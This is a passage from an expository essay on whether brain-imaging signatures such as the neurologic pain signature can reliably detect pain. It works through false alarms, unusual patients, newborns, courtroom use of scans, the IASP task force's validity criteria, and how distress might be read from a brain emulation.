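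The photographs may also have been an easy test. The NPS response to them was well below zero because they activated areas where the signature has negative weights, including some areas involved in vision. The response to observed pain may therefore have been low partly because the participants were looking at pictures. An event that people feel in their bodies, with little to look at, would not lower the score in this way.

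Whatever the reason, the NPS would probably give a low score to a parent in agony at watching a child undergo a painful procedure.

### Breathlessness and finger tapping

Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, including Wager, tested the NPS with non-painful bodily events in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness* (2021). In the first of two experiments, 40 healthy people breathed through a device that sometimes made it hard to inhale. A shape on a screen warned them 5 to 15 seconds beforehand. At other times, the word "TAP" told them to touch their right thumb to their fingers for 15 seconds.

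Breathlessness, waiting to become breathless and finger tapping all raised the NPS response, even though finger tapping is neither painful nor unpleasant. The effect was large for breathlessness (d = 0.90) and for waiting (d = 0.81), and largest for tapping (d = 1.44). The order may not mean much, because the researchers compared breathlessness with easy breathing but tapping with the scanner's baseline.

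The second experiment repeated the breathing task with 19 people, once during an infusion of salt water and once during an infusion of the opioid remifentanil. With salt water, the NPS again responded both to breathlessness and to waiting for it. The opioid appeared to lower the response to breathlessness from 37.8 to 12.8, although the P value of 0.06 just missed the usual cut-off. The fall was statistically significant in several regions of the signature. Remifentanil had lowered the NPS response to painful heat in a 2013 study. If it lowers the response to breathlessness too, a doctor cannot conclude that a patient was in pain just because the score fell after an opioid.

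Harrison and colleagues point out that a positive test requires a score above the threshold, not just above zero. Neither experiment included a painful stimulus, so nobody knows whether pain would have produced a higher score in the same people than breathlessness or tapping did. The study therefore shows that false alarms are possible, but not how often they would happen.

This defence of the signature is fair, but it is little help to a doctor. The researchers say the ideal test would measure each person's response to several levels of stimulation known to be painful, and then compare the unknown state with those responses. To do this with a patient who can't speak, the doctor would have to apply stimuli that might hurt, without being able to ask whether they did.

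The researchers also suggest a more selective test, which would require a response in the signature's dorsal posterior insula as well as a high overall score. Painful stimuli routinely activate this region, but none of the conditions raised the score there. The rule might therefore exclude breathlessness and tapping, but it would need testing against many other states. In 2015, researchers claimed that this region was one of two specific to pain, but later studies found that it also responds to stimuli that don't hurt.

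Harrison and colleagues concede that brain measures such as the NPS measure physiological processes linked to pain, not pain itself. They also consider the possibility that current scanners cannot detect a pattern specific to pain. Pain makes people attend to their bodies and prepare to act. If those processes are part of pain, any accurate signature of pain will include them, so it will also respond somewhat when they occur for other reasons.

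### Pinpricks that don't hurt

One objection to the salience argument is that a stimulus described as non-painful may have been slightly painful. To rule this out, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned two people who had never been able to feel pain. Both had mutations in SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7. Sensory nerves need this channel to send the signals that normally cause pain, but not for touch.

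The researchers tested two people with the mutations and four people of similar age who feel pain normally. They pressed a fine point against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for a second each time, with a force about equal to the weight of 47 grams. The two groups rated the strength of the sensation about equally, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The comparison group rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the two people with the mutations felt none. Yet both had activity in the usual pain regions, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in any region they tested.

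Salomons and colleagues measured only the activity of brain regions and did not apply the NPS or any other signature, so their experiment does not show that the NPS would have given a false alarm.

Wager objected that the researchers had not isolated the activity related to pain in the comparison group, so they could not say it was the same in the two people who could not feel pain. Suppose, for example, that a pinprick produces 8 units of activity through touch and attention in everybody, plus 2 units through pain in those who can feel it, for totals of 8 units in people who feel no pain and 10 in those who do. If people commonly differ by 3 or 4 units for unrelated reasons, a study of six people will probably miss the difference. Wager would have used pinpricks of several strengths and compared how steeply activity rose in each group. Any extra rise in the people who felt pain could then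 reflect the pain.

His objection weakens the claim that the two groups responded equally, but not the simpler finding that two people had clear activity in these regions and felt no pain. Mouraux, who was not involved, said he would be more cautious if this were the only evidence, but found it convincing alongside the earlier work on salience.

The activity may not even have reflected nociception. The mutations act on nerves outside the brain, so the two people's brains may have been responding only to touch. But Ramirez, Habib and colleagues report in *Null Mutation in SCN9A in which noxious stimuli can be detected* that a person with this kind of mutation can detect harmful stimuli without feeling pain. Either way, an observer who saw only the regional activity would have had no reason to suspect that these two people were not in pain.

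### Pain after losing the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala

The opposite error is to conclude that someone can't be suffering because the usual regions are inactive or missing. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man called Roger. When he was 28, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. Many researchers thought that the unpleasantness of pain depended on these structures. At 55, Roger had severe amnesia, but his intelligence, language and attention were in the normal range.

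On four days, the researchers put one of his hands in water at 33 °C for comparison, then in water at 0 °C. A curtain hid the hand, and they did not tell him which temperature to expect. He rated either how strong or how unpleasant the pain was, and the researchers repeated the question every 30 seconds because of his amnesia.

Roger's ratings reached the maximum of 10 in three of the four cold trials and 8.7 in the other, but stayed at or near zero in the warm water. He took his hand out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men in an earlier experiment. He cried out, his heart rate rose, and a specialist who did not know which trials were cold saw signs of pain in his face only during those trials. Together, these results make it hard to believe that he was merely using words he had learned for such occasions.

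Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala are not necessary for suffering from pain. They suggest that these regions may do more to regulate it, which would explain why Roger reacted so strongly. Evidence from surgery is mixed. Surgeons have damaged part of the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve chronic pain, and many patients said they still felt the pain but were less distressed by it. However, most studies of the surgery had poor controls. The only two that tested patients with measured heat found that the heat seemed more intense and more unpleasant after the operation.

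One patient cannot show how most brains produce pain. Roger's brain had almost three decades to reorganise, and his thalamus, brainstem and most of his somatosensory cortex survived. Feinstein and colleagues reply that if other areas can take over, the lost ones were not necessary. That seems right, but the lost areas may still help to produce pain in an undamaged brain. Activity in them could therefore be a good sign of pain in nearly everybody, even though it is no use for detecting pain in Roger.

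The researchers scanned Roger while he was in pain to find out which areas had taken over. He moved too much for the scans to be usable, so the study tested neither a signature nor regional activity. His NPS score can therefore only be inferred. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex carry some of the signature's main positive weights, and dead tissue adds nothing to the score. Suppose these regions normally supply 60% of the signature response (an invented figure). Pain that would have scored 2.5 before the damage would then score 1.0, which is below the 2013 threshold of 1.40.

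Extra activity elsewhere might make up the difference, but only in areas where the signature has positive weights. Feinstein and colleagues cite two patients with damage to the left insula who found heat more painful than other people did. Those patients had unusually high activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which is not among the main regions that Wager and colleagues list for the NPS.

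The people with SCN9A mutations had activity in the usual regions but felt no pain, and Roger felt pain despite lacking most of those regions. Signatures get much of their information from these regions, so they may give wrong results for people like these. Neither case provides an error rate for any signature, and nobody knows what sensitivity and specificity to use in Bayes' rule for such people.

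### Newborns

Newborn babies are the largest group whose pain doctors have to judge without any self-report, and their brains differ from those of the adults whose data supplied the brain signatures' weights. *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015) compared newborns with adults by brain region. Of the 20 regions that were active in adults after a potentially painful stimulus, 18 were also active in newborns. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex.

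Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, applied adult signatures to 37 healthy newborns aged 1 to 11 days. They scanned 15 before the hospital's research centre replaced its scanner and 22 afterwards. They touched each baby's left foot with a fine point, using forces equal to the weight of about 7 and 13 grams. Neither force visibly distresses babies. Ten adults received the same stimuli and two stronger ones, and all rated the 13-gram force as mildly painful.

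The researchers calculated how closely each brain map resembled the signature, on a scale from −1 to 1, instead of using the signature response itself. This removes differences in the overall strength of the activity. At the higher force, the babies' maps resembled the NPS more than expected by chance in both groups (P = 0.048 and 0.001). The similarity was slight, at most about 0.02, but it was not much higher in adults given the same stimuli.

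SIIPS1, a signature of the aspects of pain that the NPS doesn't capture, was present in the adults but not in the babies. Duff and colleagues suggest that newborns lack the expectations and understanding of context that shape adult pain. Alternatively, these influences may already exist in newborns but produce a different pattern in an immature brain.

The babies and the adults got similar NPS totals from different patterns of brain activity. In areas with positive weights, the babies' activity matched the signature better than the adults' did. In areas with negative weights, the babies' activity rose where the signature predicts a fall. These two differences partly cancelled out, which made the totals similar.

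It is also unclear whether the babies' scores reflected how strong the stimulus was. The difference between the two forces was not significant in either group of babies. It became significant only when the researchers combined the groups and limited the analysis to areas with positive weights. The article lists this among its limitations and says the study did not confirm intensity encoding in infants, although its summary says the NPS reliably encoded intensity in both adults and infants.

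Duff and colleagues tested only the adults with four other signatures, including PINES and the signature for observed pain. They had decided to use in babies only signatures that responded in adults, and these four did not. The babies also received no harmless stimulus for comparison, so their NPS results could reflect touch or the reflex movements that the stimuli they received trigger in newborns. Harrison and colleagues later found that the NPS responds to movement. Duff and colleagues say further control conditions are needed to establish whether the NPS is specific to pain in infants.

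In adults, the researchers could compare the NPS with what people said, and the two had a correlation of 0.61. Babies can't report what they feel, so nobody can calculate how often the signature is right about them. This is the hardest problem, and more control conditions would not solve it. The results are consistent with newborns feeling mild pain much as adults do, feeling it more intensely because their brains cannot yet control it, or feeling nothing even though their brains register the stimulus.

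Other signs don't settle the question. Babies grimace and cry when they are in pain, but some also score high on behavioural pain scales during nappy changes. EEG responses to harmful stimuli have proved useful in trials of painkillers for infants, but Duff and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot link those responses directly to what a baby feels. Even if the scan, the EEG and the baby's face all indicated pain, they might reflect only nociception and not felt pain.

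Duff and colleagues propose applying the signatures to children aged six and over, who can describe their pain. If the NPS matched the reports of six-year-olds as well as it matches those of adults, we would have more reason to trust it in slightly younger children. But the brain changes a great deal between birth and age six, and for the first part of that period there would still be no reports to check the signature against.

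## Why pain researchers advise against brain scans as a test of pain

The companies that sell brain scans as evidence of pain have marketed them to adults who can describe their pain but expect an employer or insurer to doubt them, rather than for use with newborns or unconscious patients. In the United States, these scans reached the courts before researchers had agreed on how to evaluate them. In 2017, a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) advised against using them to support or dispute a person's claim of chronic pain.

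### The truck driver's scan

In 2005, a hose came loose at an asphalt plant in Tucson, Arizona, and sprayed truck driver Carl Koch with molten tar. His burns healed, but more than a year later he said his right arm still hurt too much for him to work. He sued his employer, Western Emulsions, whose lawyer alleged he was faking. The American Bar Association's *Personal injury lawyers turn to neuroscience to back claims of chronic pain* (2016) gives the fullest account of the case.

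Koch's lawyer, Roger Strassburg, called fMRI laboratories until Joy Hirsch, a neuroscientist then at Columbia University, agreed to scan Koch for free. In May 2007, she scanned him while he squeezed a rubber ball, first with one hand and then the other. Koch rated the pain in his right arm at 3 to 4 out of 10 at rest and 9.5 while squeezing, and reported no pain in his left arm. Hirsch found increased activity in the superior frontal gyrus, the cingulate gyrus and the primary motor areas, which she described as part of a well-known pain circuit. She concluded that the scans were consistent with his ratings.

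Western Emulsions hired Sean Mackey, a pain specialist at Stanford University, to challenge Hirsch. He argued that Koch might simply have been thinking about pain, and that people can change their brain activity by imagining that a pain is worse than it is. In an experiment he published in 2005, volunteers touching a hot plate learned to change their brain activity this way while watching a video of flames that grew or shrank with it. Hirsch replied that imagined pain produces its own signals, which she had not seen in Koch.

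The company asked the judge to exclude her testimony under the Frye standard, which admits an expert's technique only if the relevant scientists generally accept it. The judge refused because Hirsch had reached her conclusion by inductive reasoning from her own research, so the standard did not apply, and he said lawyers could test the conclusion's validity by questioning her. The company soon settled for $800,000, before lawyers could question her in front of a jury, so the case doesn't show whether a jury would have believed the scan. Scientific American's *Pain Cases May Usher Brain Scans into the Courtroom* quotes Strassburg as saying that the settlement was more than ten times the company's first offer.

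The IASP task force dates the ruling to 2015, but it probably came several years earlier. The American Bar Association's article places the case before experiments from 2010, and Scientific American was already reporting the settlement in February 2015. The case seems to have become widely known that year.

Karen Davis, a neuroscientist at the University of Toronto who chaired the task force, lists six objections to Hirsch's test in *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain* (2016):

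- Hirsch had no background in pain research.
- She tested pain that she had provoked, not the constant pain Koch complained of.
- Nothing linked his chronic pain to a specific brain response.
- She had no control conditions to rule out other causes of the activity, such as salience.
- She took no precautions against deception.
- She did not show that her analysis was rigorous and repeatable, or that Koch's response was abnormal compared with that of healthy people.

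The first objection is the weakest, because who invented a test doesn't affect whether it works. The fourth is much more serious. Squeezing with the left hand was a partial control, because it involved the same movement. But Koch had good reason to pay more attention to his right arm, and someone who finds squeezing painful may also squeeze differently. Motor areas become active whenever people move their hands, and in Harrison and colleagues' experiments, finger tapping alone raised the NPS response.

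### Scans for sale

After the settlement, other lawyers began asking Hirsch for scans. By 2016 she had scanned dozens of people but had rarely appeared in court, because most cases settled.

Millennium Magnetic Technologies, a company in Connecticut, charged $4,850 to scan a customer's brain before, during and after its staff provoked the customer's pain. Its only publication on the method was a study of one patient. Wager objected that nobody can validate a test on a single person, because emotion, expectation or head movement could explain the result, and compared the practice to reading tea leaves. A Californian company, Chronic Pain Diagnostics, planned to compare each customer's response to an electric shock with scans of 30 people, some of whom had chronic pain. It claimed an accuracy of 92%. Vania Apkarian, who studies chronic back pain at Northwestern University, thought 30 people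 were too few.

One of Millennium's customers, whom Scientific American calls Annie, hurt her back when she slipped in a restaurant. Her lawyers expected her case to go to trial in Alabama in early 2015, and it could have set a precedent there. A year later, the American Bar Association reported that Millennium had provided scans for about a dozen plaintiffs and that all the cases had settled, so Annie's presumably did too. Because most injury claims settle, court records are a poor guide to how often scans affect compensation.

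Settlements also hide a selection problem. A claimant whose scan shows nothing unusual has no reason to submit it, so the other side mostly sees positive scans. Millennium's chief executive, Steven Levy, said his company could not prove that a patient was not in pain. That caution is sensible, but if a positive scan makes pain more likely, a negative one must make it at least slightly less likely. A company therefore cannot consistently treat only positive scans as evidence.

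### What the task force concluded

The IASP set up the task force in 2015 to examine whether a brain scan could diagnose chronic pain and to advise health systems and governments. That June, Irene Tracey of Oxford and Henry Greely of Stanford Law School, who both joined the task force, took part in a Harvard conference on the same subject. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Pain on the Brain* (2015), one question there was whether a scan could serve as a "painometer" in court.

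The other members included Mackey, who had given evidence against Koch's scan; Wager, who had led the work on the NPS; and Giandomenico Iannetti, who had argued that much of the brain activity during pain reflects salience. Amanda Pustilnik, a law professor at the University of Maryland, chaired the working groups on legal cases and on ethics, while Wager chaired the one on imaging technology. Davis combined the groups' reports, and all the members revised the result. They did no new experiments, so their statement is expert opinion, but one of the experts who signed it, Wager, had himself led the development of a brain measure of pain.

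In *Brain imaging tests for chronic pain* (2017), Davis, Flor and colleagues conclude that using current scans as a "pain lie detector" is not justified. That rules out using a scan to show either that an insurance claimant is lying or that the claimant's pain is real.

The statement covers chronic pain in medicine and law, but not grief, fear or other distress. The task force does not claim that a valid test is impossible. It encourages researchers to use imaging to study how pain arises, why it persists and which parts of the brain drugs should target. It also accepts that experts could use brain research in court to explain chronic pain in general, as long as they warn that the research neither proves nor disproves the claim being heard.

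### The seven criteria

The task force proposed seven criteria for a valid brain test of pain, and wrote that existing measures did not yet adequately meet them. It intended the criteria for any biomarker of pain, meaning any biological measurement used as a sign of pain. A measure can meet each criterion to varying degrees, and some uses may require stronger evidence than others. The task force did not grade individual signatures, so the judgments about the NPS below are inferred from the studies described in earlier sections.

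Criterion 1 is a precise definition, which means developers have to specify which voxels count, how active each should be relative to the others, how to check data quality and where to set the cut-off. Saying that pain activates the insula is too vague. The NPS had met much of this criterion by 2017, because its weights are fixed and anyone who has them can calculate the same score from the same brain map. Its cut-off was the weak point and still is. For example, no single cut-off could have worked for both groups of knee patients.

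Criterion 2 is that the test works for individuals and that examiners can apply it without already knowing whether the person is in pain. The 2013 breakup experiment partly met this criterion by using a threshold from an earlier group. But Han and colleagues later found that the NPS was much worse at comparing pain between people than at tracking one person's pain, and an examiner who has no pain-free scan of a claimant would have to rely on comparisons with other people.

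The task force also wants validated procedures (criterion 3) for every step, from instructing the patient to interpreting the score. In 2017, it noted that the field had no standard way of processing scans to detect chronic pain. Han and colleagues have since worked out how many trials a reliable score needs, which would be useful in a protocol. But researchers still calculate the score in different ways, so a clinic would have to choose one method, and the choice could change the result.

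Criterion 4 concerns the quality of the individual scan. The measure should give consistent results, and the examiner needs positive and negative controls for the person in the scanner. A positive control is a pattern unrelated to pain that must appear for the test to be valid. For example, a flashing light should activate the visual cortex, and if it doesn't, a low pain score isn't evidence that the person is free of pain. A negative control is a pattern that must be absent, such as one caused by head movement. The examiner also needs a way to detect cheating, including self-inflicted pain. For example, someone claiming back pain could bite his tongue during the scan, which would cause real pain unrelated to his back.

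The NPS had no standard set of such controls in 2017, and the studies in earlier sections do not provide one. Calibrating the test with known levels of pain, as Harrison and colleagues suggest, would help. The self-regulation experiment suggests that people might not be able to cheat on the test through imagination alone, but might be able to by tapping a finger or becoming short of breath.

Criterion 5, diagnostic accuracy, covers sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, which depend on how common pain is among the people tested. Sensitivity and specificity figures for the NPS had been published by 2017, and Van Oudenhove and colleagues added more in 2020, but none are for ongoing chronic pain, the subject of most claims. Davis and colleagues argue that courts should not admit a test without an established predictive value, and point out that courts have already admitted such tests.

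Researchers can measure the accuracy of a brain scan test by comparing its results with the reports of volunteers who have no reason to lie. In a lawsuit, however, the two sides often dispute whether the claimant is lying, and a test that works on honest volunteers may not work on people who would gain from a positive result. Lie detection by fMRI has the same weakness.

Under criterion 6, other methods, such as recordings from inside the brain or experiments on animals, should support the same conclusion. The effect of remifentanil on the NPS response provided evidence of this kind in 2013. For chronic pain, later evidence points the other way. Shirvalkar and colleagues' recordings from inside patients' brains suggest that chronic pain and brief heat pain have different markers. The task force adds that even a highly accurate marker might measure something that accompanies pain in the people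 tested, rather than the activity that produces the pain.

Criterion 7 is that the results generalise to the patient's group and to the conditions of the test, including the scanner, the software, and the person's recent sleep, food and medication. Research on the NPS has made the most progress on this criterion. In 2017, most of the evidence came from studies of painful heat in healthy young adults. Researchers have since also tested the NPS with pain from internal organs and with pressure on arthritic knees. But in all these experiments, the researchers caused the pain during the scan, so the results don't establish that the signature works for a person whose back aches all day.

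### When a scan contradicts an honest report

Scan errors in either direction do harm. If a scan wrongly indicates pain, an employer may pay compensation it doesn't owe, or a doctor may give an unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. Davis considers it worse for a scan to miss real pain. The patient may lose treatment or income, and may also lose the trust of family, colleagues and doctors, who think the scan proves the patient was lying.

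She thinks even an accurate test could do harm, because requiring it shows patients that others suspect them of dishonesty and makes them prove that their pain is real. Some patients could not take the test because they have a pacemaker, are pregnant or are severely claustrophobic, and others live far from a scanner or cannot afford a scan.

The task force expects pressure to use any test that exists. Once scans are available, jurors may wonder why a claimant didn't have one and hold its absence against them. A scan could then become compulsory in practice without any law requiring it. The task force says that such technologies, when used in legal systems, most often become mandatory for marginalised groups, and many people with chronic pain already struggle to be believed. Pustilnik has also worried that patients might one day have to pass a scan to get prescription drugs or insurance. The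 neuroscientist Stuart Derbyshire told Scientific American that anyone who accepts a scan as more reliable than a person's own report must accept that the scan will override the report even when they don't want it to.

The task force states that if a patient honestly reports pain, they have pain. So for someone who can speak, a scan could only help show whether the report is honest. Pustilnik made a similar point to the American Bar Association, suggesting that if the main legal concern is lying, the law may need a lie detector rather than a pain detector. The NPS has not been validated as a lie detector. In the placebo experiments, an examiner who trusted the NPS over people's ratings could have accused many of them of misreporting their relief, although there was no good evidence that they had.

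However, a principle about honest reports doesn't help a judge who doesn't know whether a report is honest. Many patients also want a test, hoping it will convince people who doubt them. The article *Scanning for Justice* argues that neuroscience could help people with "invisible" injuries, such as concussion or post-traumatic stress disorder, to bring claims that courts have been reluctant to accept. A test could therefore help patients who aren't believed, but it could also harm them if it is inaccurate. The advice against scans thus depends on how accurate they are, as well as on respect for what patients say.

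### The case for an imperfect test

Courts have to decide claims about pain every day, so they can't wait for certainty. In *Pain Detection and the Privacy of Subjective Experience* (2007), the law professor Adam Kolber examined how brain imaging might eventually help. He writes that awards for pain and suffering make up about half of all personal injury damages in the United States. If even a small share goes to people who fake or grossly exaggerate their pain, billions of dollars may be misdirected each year. Billions may also fail to reach people whose pain is real but who can't convince a court.

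Greely (2015), in *Neuroscience, Mindreading, and the Courts*, argues that the law already infers pain from indirect evidence. A limp may be a sign of pain, an act, or the result of an injury that no longer hurts. A friend may testify that the claimant played five sets of tennis yesterday, but the claimant might have done so on strong painkillers. A doctor may point to a bulging disc on an ordinary scan and explain that such discs often accompany back pain. Greely argues that jurors could weigh a brain scan alongside such evidence, but that they should ignore a scan indicating no pain if someone with a broken leg were screaming in agony.

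He imagines an expert testifying that a pattern appears in 90% of people who honestly report pain and in 5% of those who honestly report none. A positive scan would then be strong evidence, multiplying the odds of pain by 18, but no signature has shown this accuracy for chronic pain. According to the 2013 figures for painful heat and photographs of an ex-partner, a positive NPS result multiplies the odds by only about 3.

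A weak test can still be useful if people give it the right weight, but jurors may not. The task force cites research suggesting that attractive brain images can unduly influence jurors, and it advises courts to consider limiting experts on the neurobiology of chronic pain to spoken testimony. *MRI in the courtroom as witness on pain* (Bownds, 2009) describes a Stanford event where William Fletcher, a federal appeals judge, noted that courts already let witnesses say all kinds of things that may or may not be true. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect test, but jurors have far more practice doubting what people tell them than doubting brain scans.

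Pustilnik (2015), in *Imaging Brains, Changing Minds*, argued that pain imaging was reliable enough for courts to admit it for some purposes. A year later, she told the American Bar Association that experts should be able to use it to teach judges and jurors about chronic pain, but not to prove that a particular person has it. The task force took almost the same position, and both she and Greely signed its statement. Both sides accept that imaging can inform the law, and they disagree mainly about how good a test must be before it counts as evidence about one person.

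The argument for an imperfect test is strongest for people who cannot report their pain. Greely suggests that it might help infants and unconscious patients, and the task force agrees that a brain test would be especially valuable for people who can't speak. A scan could not override their account, because they have not given one. A false positive might lead to unnecessary painkillers, which carry risks, but a false negative could leave someone in agony, so a doctor might reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court would need.

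However, criteria 5 and 7 are hardest to meet for these same patients, and the task force does not explain how to meet them without reports. A doctor could still use a scan as one reason among several to give pain relief, but would have much less justification for withholding relief because of one.

### Standards since 2017

Later guidance has concentrated on medicine and drug development. In 2018, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a workshop on biomarkers for developing non-addictive painkillers, as part of HEAL, its research programme on opioid addiction and pain. Davis, Mackey, Tracey, Wager and others published the conclusions in 2020 as *Discovery and validation of biomarkers to aid the development of safe and effective pain therapeutics*. They focused on whether biomarkers could show that a drug reaches its target, or identify the patients it is most likely to help, rather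 than whether a particular claimant is in pain.

This reflects how American regulators treat biomarkers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the NIH classify them by purpose. A diagnostic biomarker shows whether someone has a condition, a prognostic one predicts how it will develop, and a response biomarker shows whether a treatment has had a biological effect. The FDA formally qualifies a biomarker for a stated context of use, so evidence that a signature responds to a drug would not qualify it to diagnose pain in a stranger.

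The NPS is better suited to measuring drug responses than to diagnosing pain. In a drug trial, researchers can scan the same people with and without the drug while applying controlled heat, and the NPS works best for this kind of comparison. But naproxen eased the knee patients' pain while hardly changing their average NPS response compared with no treatment, so a company that relied on the NPS alone might have abandoned the drug.

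Researchers can also check predictions made from brain scans. The NIH's Acute to Chronic Pain Signatures programme follows patients after surgery to find out which measurements, including brain scans, predict whose pain will become chronic. Months later, researchers can ask the patients whether they still hurt and compare their answers with the predictions.

In 2016, Wager thought objective pain detection was not yet ready for court but was close, and Greely was also optimistic. The 2026 review of fMRI in neuropathic pain still describes the method as only beginning to enter clinical use.

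## Reading distress from an unedited emulation

Distress would in some ways be easier to read in an unedited emulation than in a newborn. The emulation's circuits would work like an adult's, and it could say how it felt if its builders gave it a way to speak. But researchers could not scan it with fMRI, because fMRI measures changes in the oxygen level of blood, which software lacks.

Builders could simulate the blood supply too, but they have little reason to. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists the regulation of local blood flow among the processes whose effects on behaviour could be very hard to detect, and adds that some of its features, such as a limited oxygen supply, might be undesirable to copy. An emulation could therefore think, talk and complain normally without a simulated blood supply, which the scanner's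 measurements depend on.

### From simulated neurons to a synthetic scan

Nobody has applied a pain signature to an emulated human brain, so what follows is inference from how real scans work. To use the NPS, engineers would have to calculate the scan the brain would produce if it had blood vessels. They would add up the activity of the simulated neurons, convert it into a blood response, average that into voxels, and multiply each voxel by its weight.

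To produce a synthetic brain scan from an emulation, researchers would first have to decide what counts as activity. Neurons use a lot of energy handling the signals they receive, as well as sending spikes. A region that receives many signals but sends few spikes can still draw extra blood, so a scan based on spikes alone would understate its activity. Chemical messengers and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also help control the blood vessels, and the emulation might not include them.

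A common model of the blood response is

b(t) = h₀n(t) + h₁n(t − 1) + h₂n(t − 2) + …

Here n(t) is the neural activity at second t, b(t) is the blood signal, and each h is the effect of neural activity on the blood signal after a given number of seconds. In healthy adults, the effect usually peaks after about five seconds and takes twenty or so to die away. The values of h differ between people and between brain regions. Engineers could not measure them in the emulation, so they would have to use averages or fit them to scans from when the person was alive.

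A forced-choice test still works if the model overstates the blood response by the same factor everywhere, but it can fail if the model is wrong about only one region. For example, the three-voxel brain from earlier has weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. In one state, only the first voxel is active, at 2, so the score is 1.0. In another, only the second voxel is active, at 4, so the score is 0.8. If the model overstates the second voxel's blood response by half, the second score becomes 1.2, and the test picks the wrong state as the more painful one.

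Averaging into voxels also requires aligning the emulation with a standard map of the brain, because the signature's weights belong to positions on that map. Preserving and slicing a brain changes its shape, so engineers would have to stretch the emulation back to fit the map. An error of a few millimetres could move activity from an area with positive weights to one with negative weights.

Even a perfect synthetic scan would have the signature's known faults. If the emulation tapped a simulated finger, its NPS response would presumably rise, as it does in people. The synthetic scan would also need its own threshold, since thresholds don't transfer reliably even between real scanners.

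The best check of the synthetic scans would use real scans made before the person died. Researchers could scan someone during painful heat and later send the emulation the same signals that the heated arm had sent to the brain. They could use some of the old scans to adjust the blood model and the rest to test it. A good match would show that the synthetic scans were accurate, but not that the emulation felt the heat, because a faithful copy should produce the original's scans whether or not it feels anything.

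An emulation that passed this test could probably also rate the heat out of ten, which would make the scan less necessary. The scan would be more useful for an emulation that had no speech interface or ran too fast for anyone to talk to.

### Cells that encode unpleasantness

Researchers could also skip the blood model and read the simulated neurons directly. Experiments on mice give some idea of what they might look for. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (2018), Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and recorded from the basolateral amygdala, which helps give experiences their emotional value. A fluorescent protein made the cells glow when active. The researchers recorded about 117 active cells per session while pricking one of the mouse's hind paws with a pin or putting a drop of very hot or very cold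 liquid on it.

About 24% of the active cells responded to at least one of these painful stimuli. Many of these cells also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste, a loud noise or a puff of air in the face, but about 6% of the recorded cells responded only to the painful stimuli. The mouse reacted more strongly when more of the pain-responsive cells became active.

Painful heat activated 15% of the cells and sugar water activated 18%. The two groups were mostly different cells, but they were intermixed in the same tissue. A voxel covering that tissue might therefore give a similar reading for both stimuli, although the blood response doesn't depend only on the number of active cells. Direct access to the cells would show which group was active.

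To test whether the cells mattered, the researchers used genetically modified mice in which they could mark cells active during pinpricks. The marked cells produced an artificial receptor, and a drug that acts on this receptor silenced them. The mice still noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws away, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track with painfully hot and cold ends, they visited those ends more often and stayed longer. Silencing the cells did not change how anxious the mice were in a maze or reduce their interest in sugar.

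The cells also seemed to matter in chronic pain. After a nerve injury, a light touch activated many more of the pain-responsive cells than before. When the researchers silenced cells that responded to light touch in injured mice, the mice mostly stopped avoiding a cold floor, although their paws were still oversensitive.

These results suggest that detecting a painful stimulus and finding it unpleasant depend on partly separate processes in the brain. But mice can't say how they feel. A mouse that stops avoiding a hot surface may no longer mind the heat, or it may mind as much as before but have lost the drive to act on it. Corder and colleagues say that activity in these cells cannot account for the whole experience of pain.

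Evidence from people conflicts on whether pain requires the amygdala. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* describes a patient known as H.M., whose surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, including the amygdala, to treat epilepsy. Afterwards, he did not find even the hottest stimulus in a test painful. But Roger, who also had no amygdala, found ice water extremely painful. Monitoring only the amygdala would have missed his pain.

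Later animal work has studied brain regions other than the amygdala. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024), from Corder's group, found cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of mice whose activity reflected spontaneous pain behaviour and changed under morphine. According to Penn Medicine, the team has since published the work in Nature and hopes to develop a gene therapy that reduces pain without affecting the rest of the brain.

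In rat experiments reviewed in *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, destroying cells with opioid receptors in the front of this region stopped pain relief from being rewarding. Treatment still reduced the animals' sensitivity to heat and touch, and cocaine was still rewarding. *Recent progress in chronic pain-related negative emotions and cognitive dysfunction* describes one pathway out of the same region linked to anxiety-like behaviour during pain and another linked to depression-like behaviour. Given these findings, one small group of cells is unlikely to be a complete marker of distress.

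### What full access leaves unknown

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, are optimistic about measuring suffering in software because, inside a computer, "everything is measurable precisely as well as constantly". They propose that uploaded people in virtual worlds should perceive indicators of suffering in the characters they meet and stop what they are doing when the indicators reach a threshold.

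Full access would remove some of the problems with brain scans. Scanners add noise, and Han and colleagues found that an excellent NPS measurement takes at least 60 trials of painful heat. An emulation's activity could be read without scanner noise after a single trial. Using fewer trials also matters morally, because if the emulation can feel pain, each trial would hurt it.

But measuring precisely doesn't settle which measurements indicate suffering, or where the threshold should be. Ziesche and Yampolskiy cite the nociceptive flexion reflex, which pulls a limb away from something harmful, as one reliable and objective measure. In the mouse experiments, withdrawal reflexes persisted while the signs of unpleasantness faded, so even a perfect recording of the reflex in an emulation could be a false alarm for suffering.

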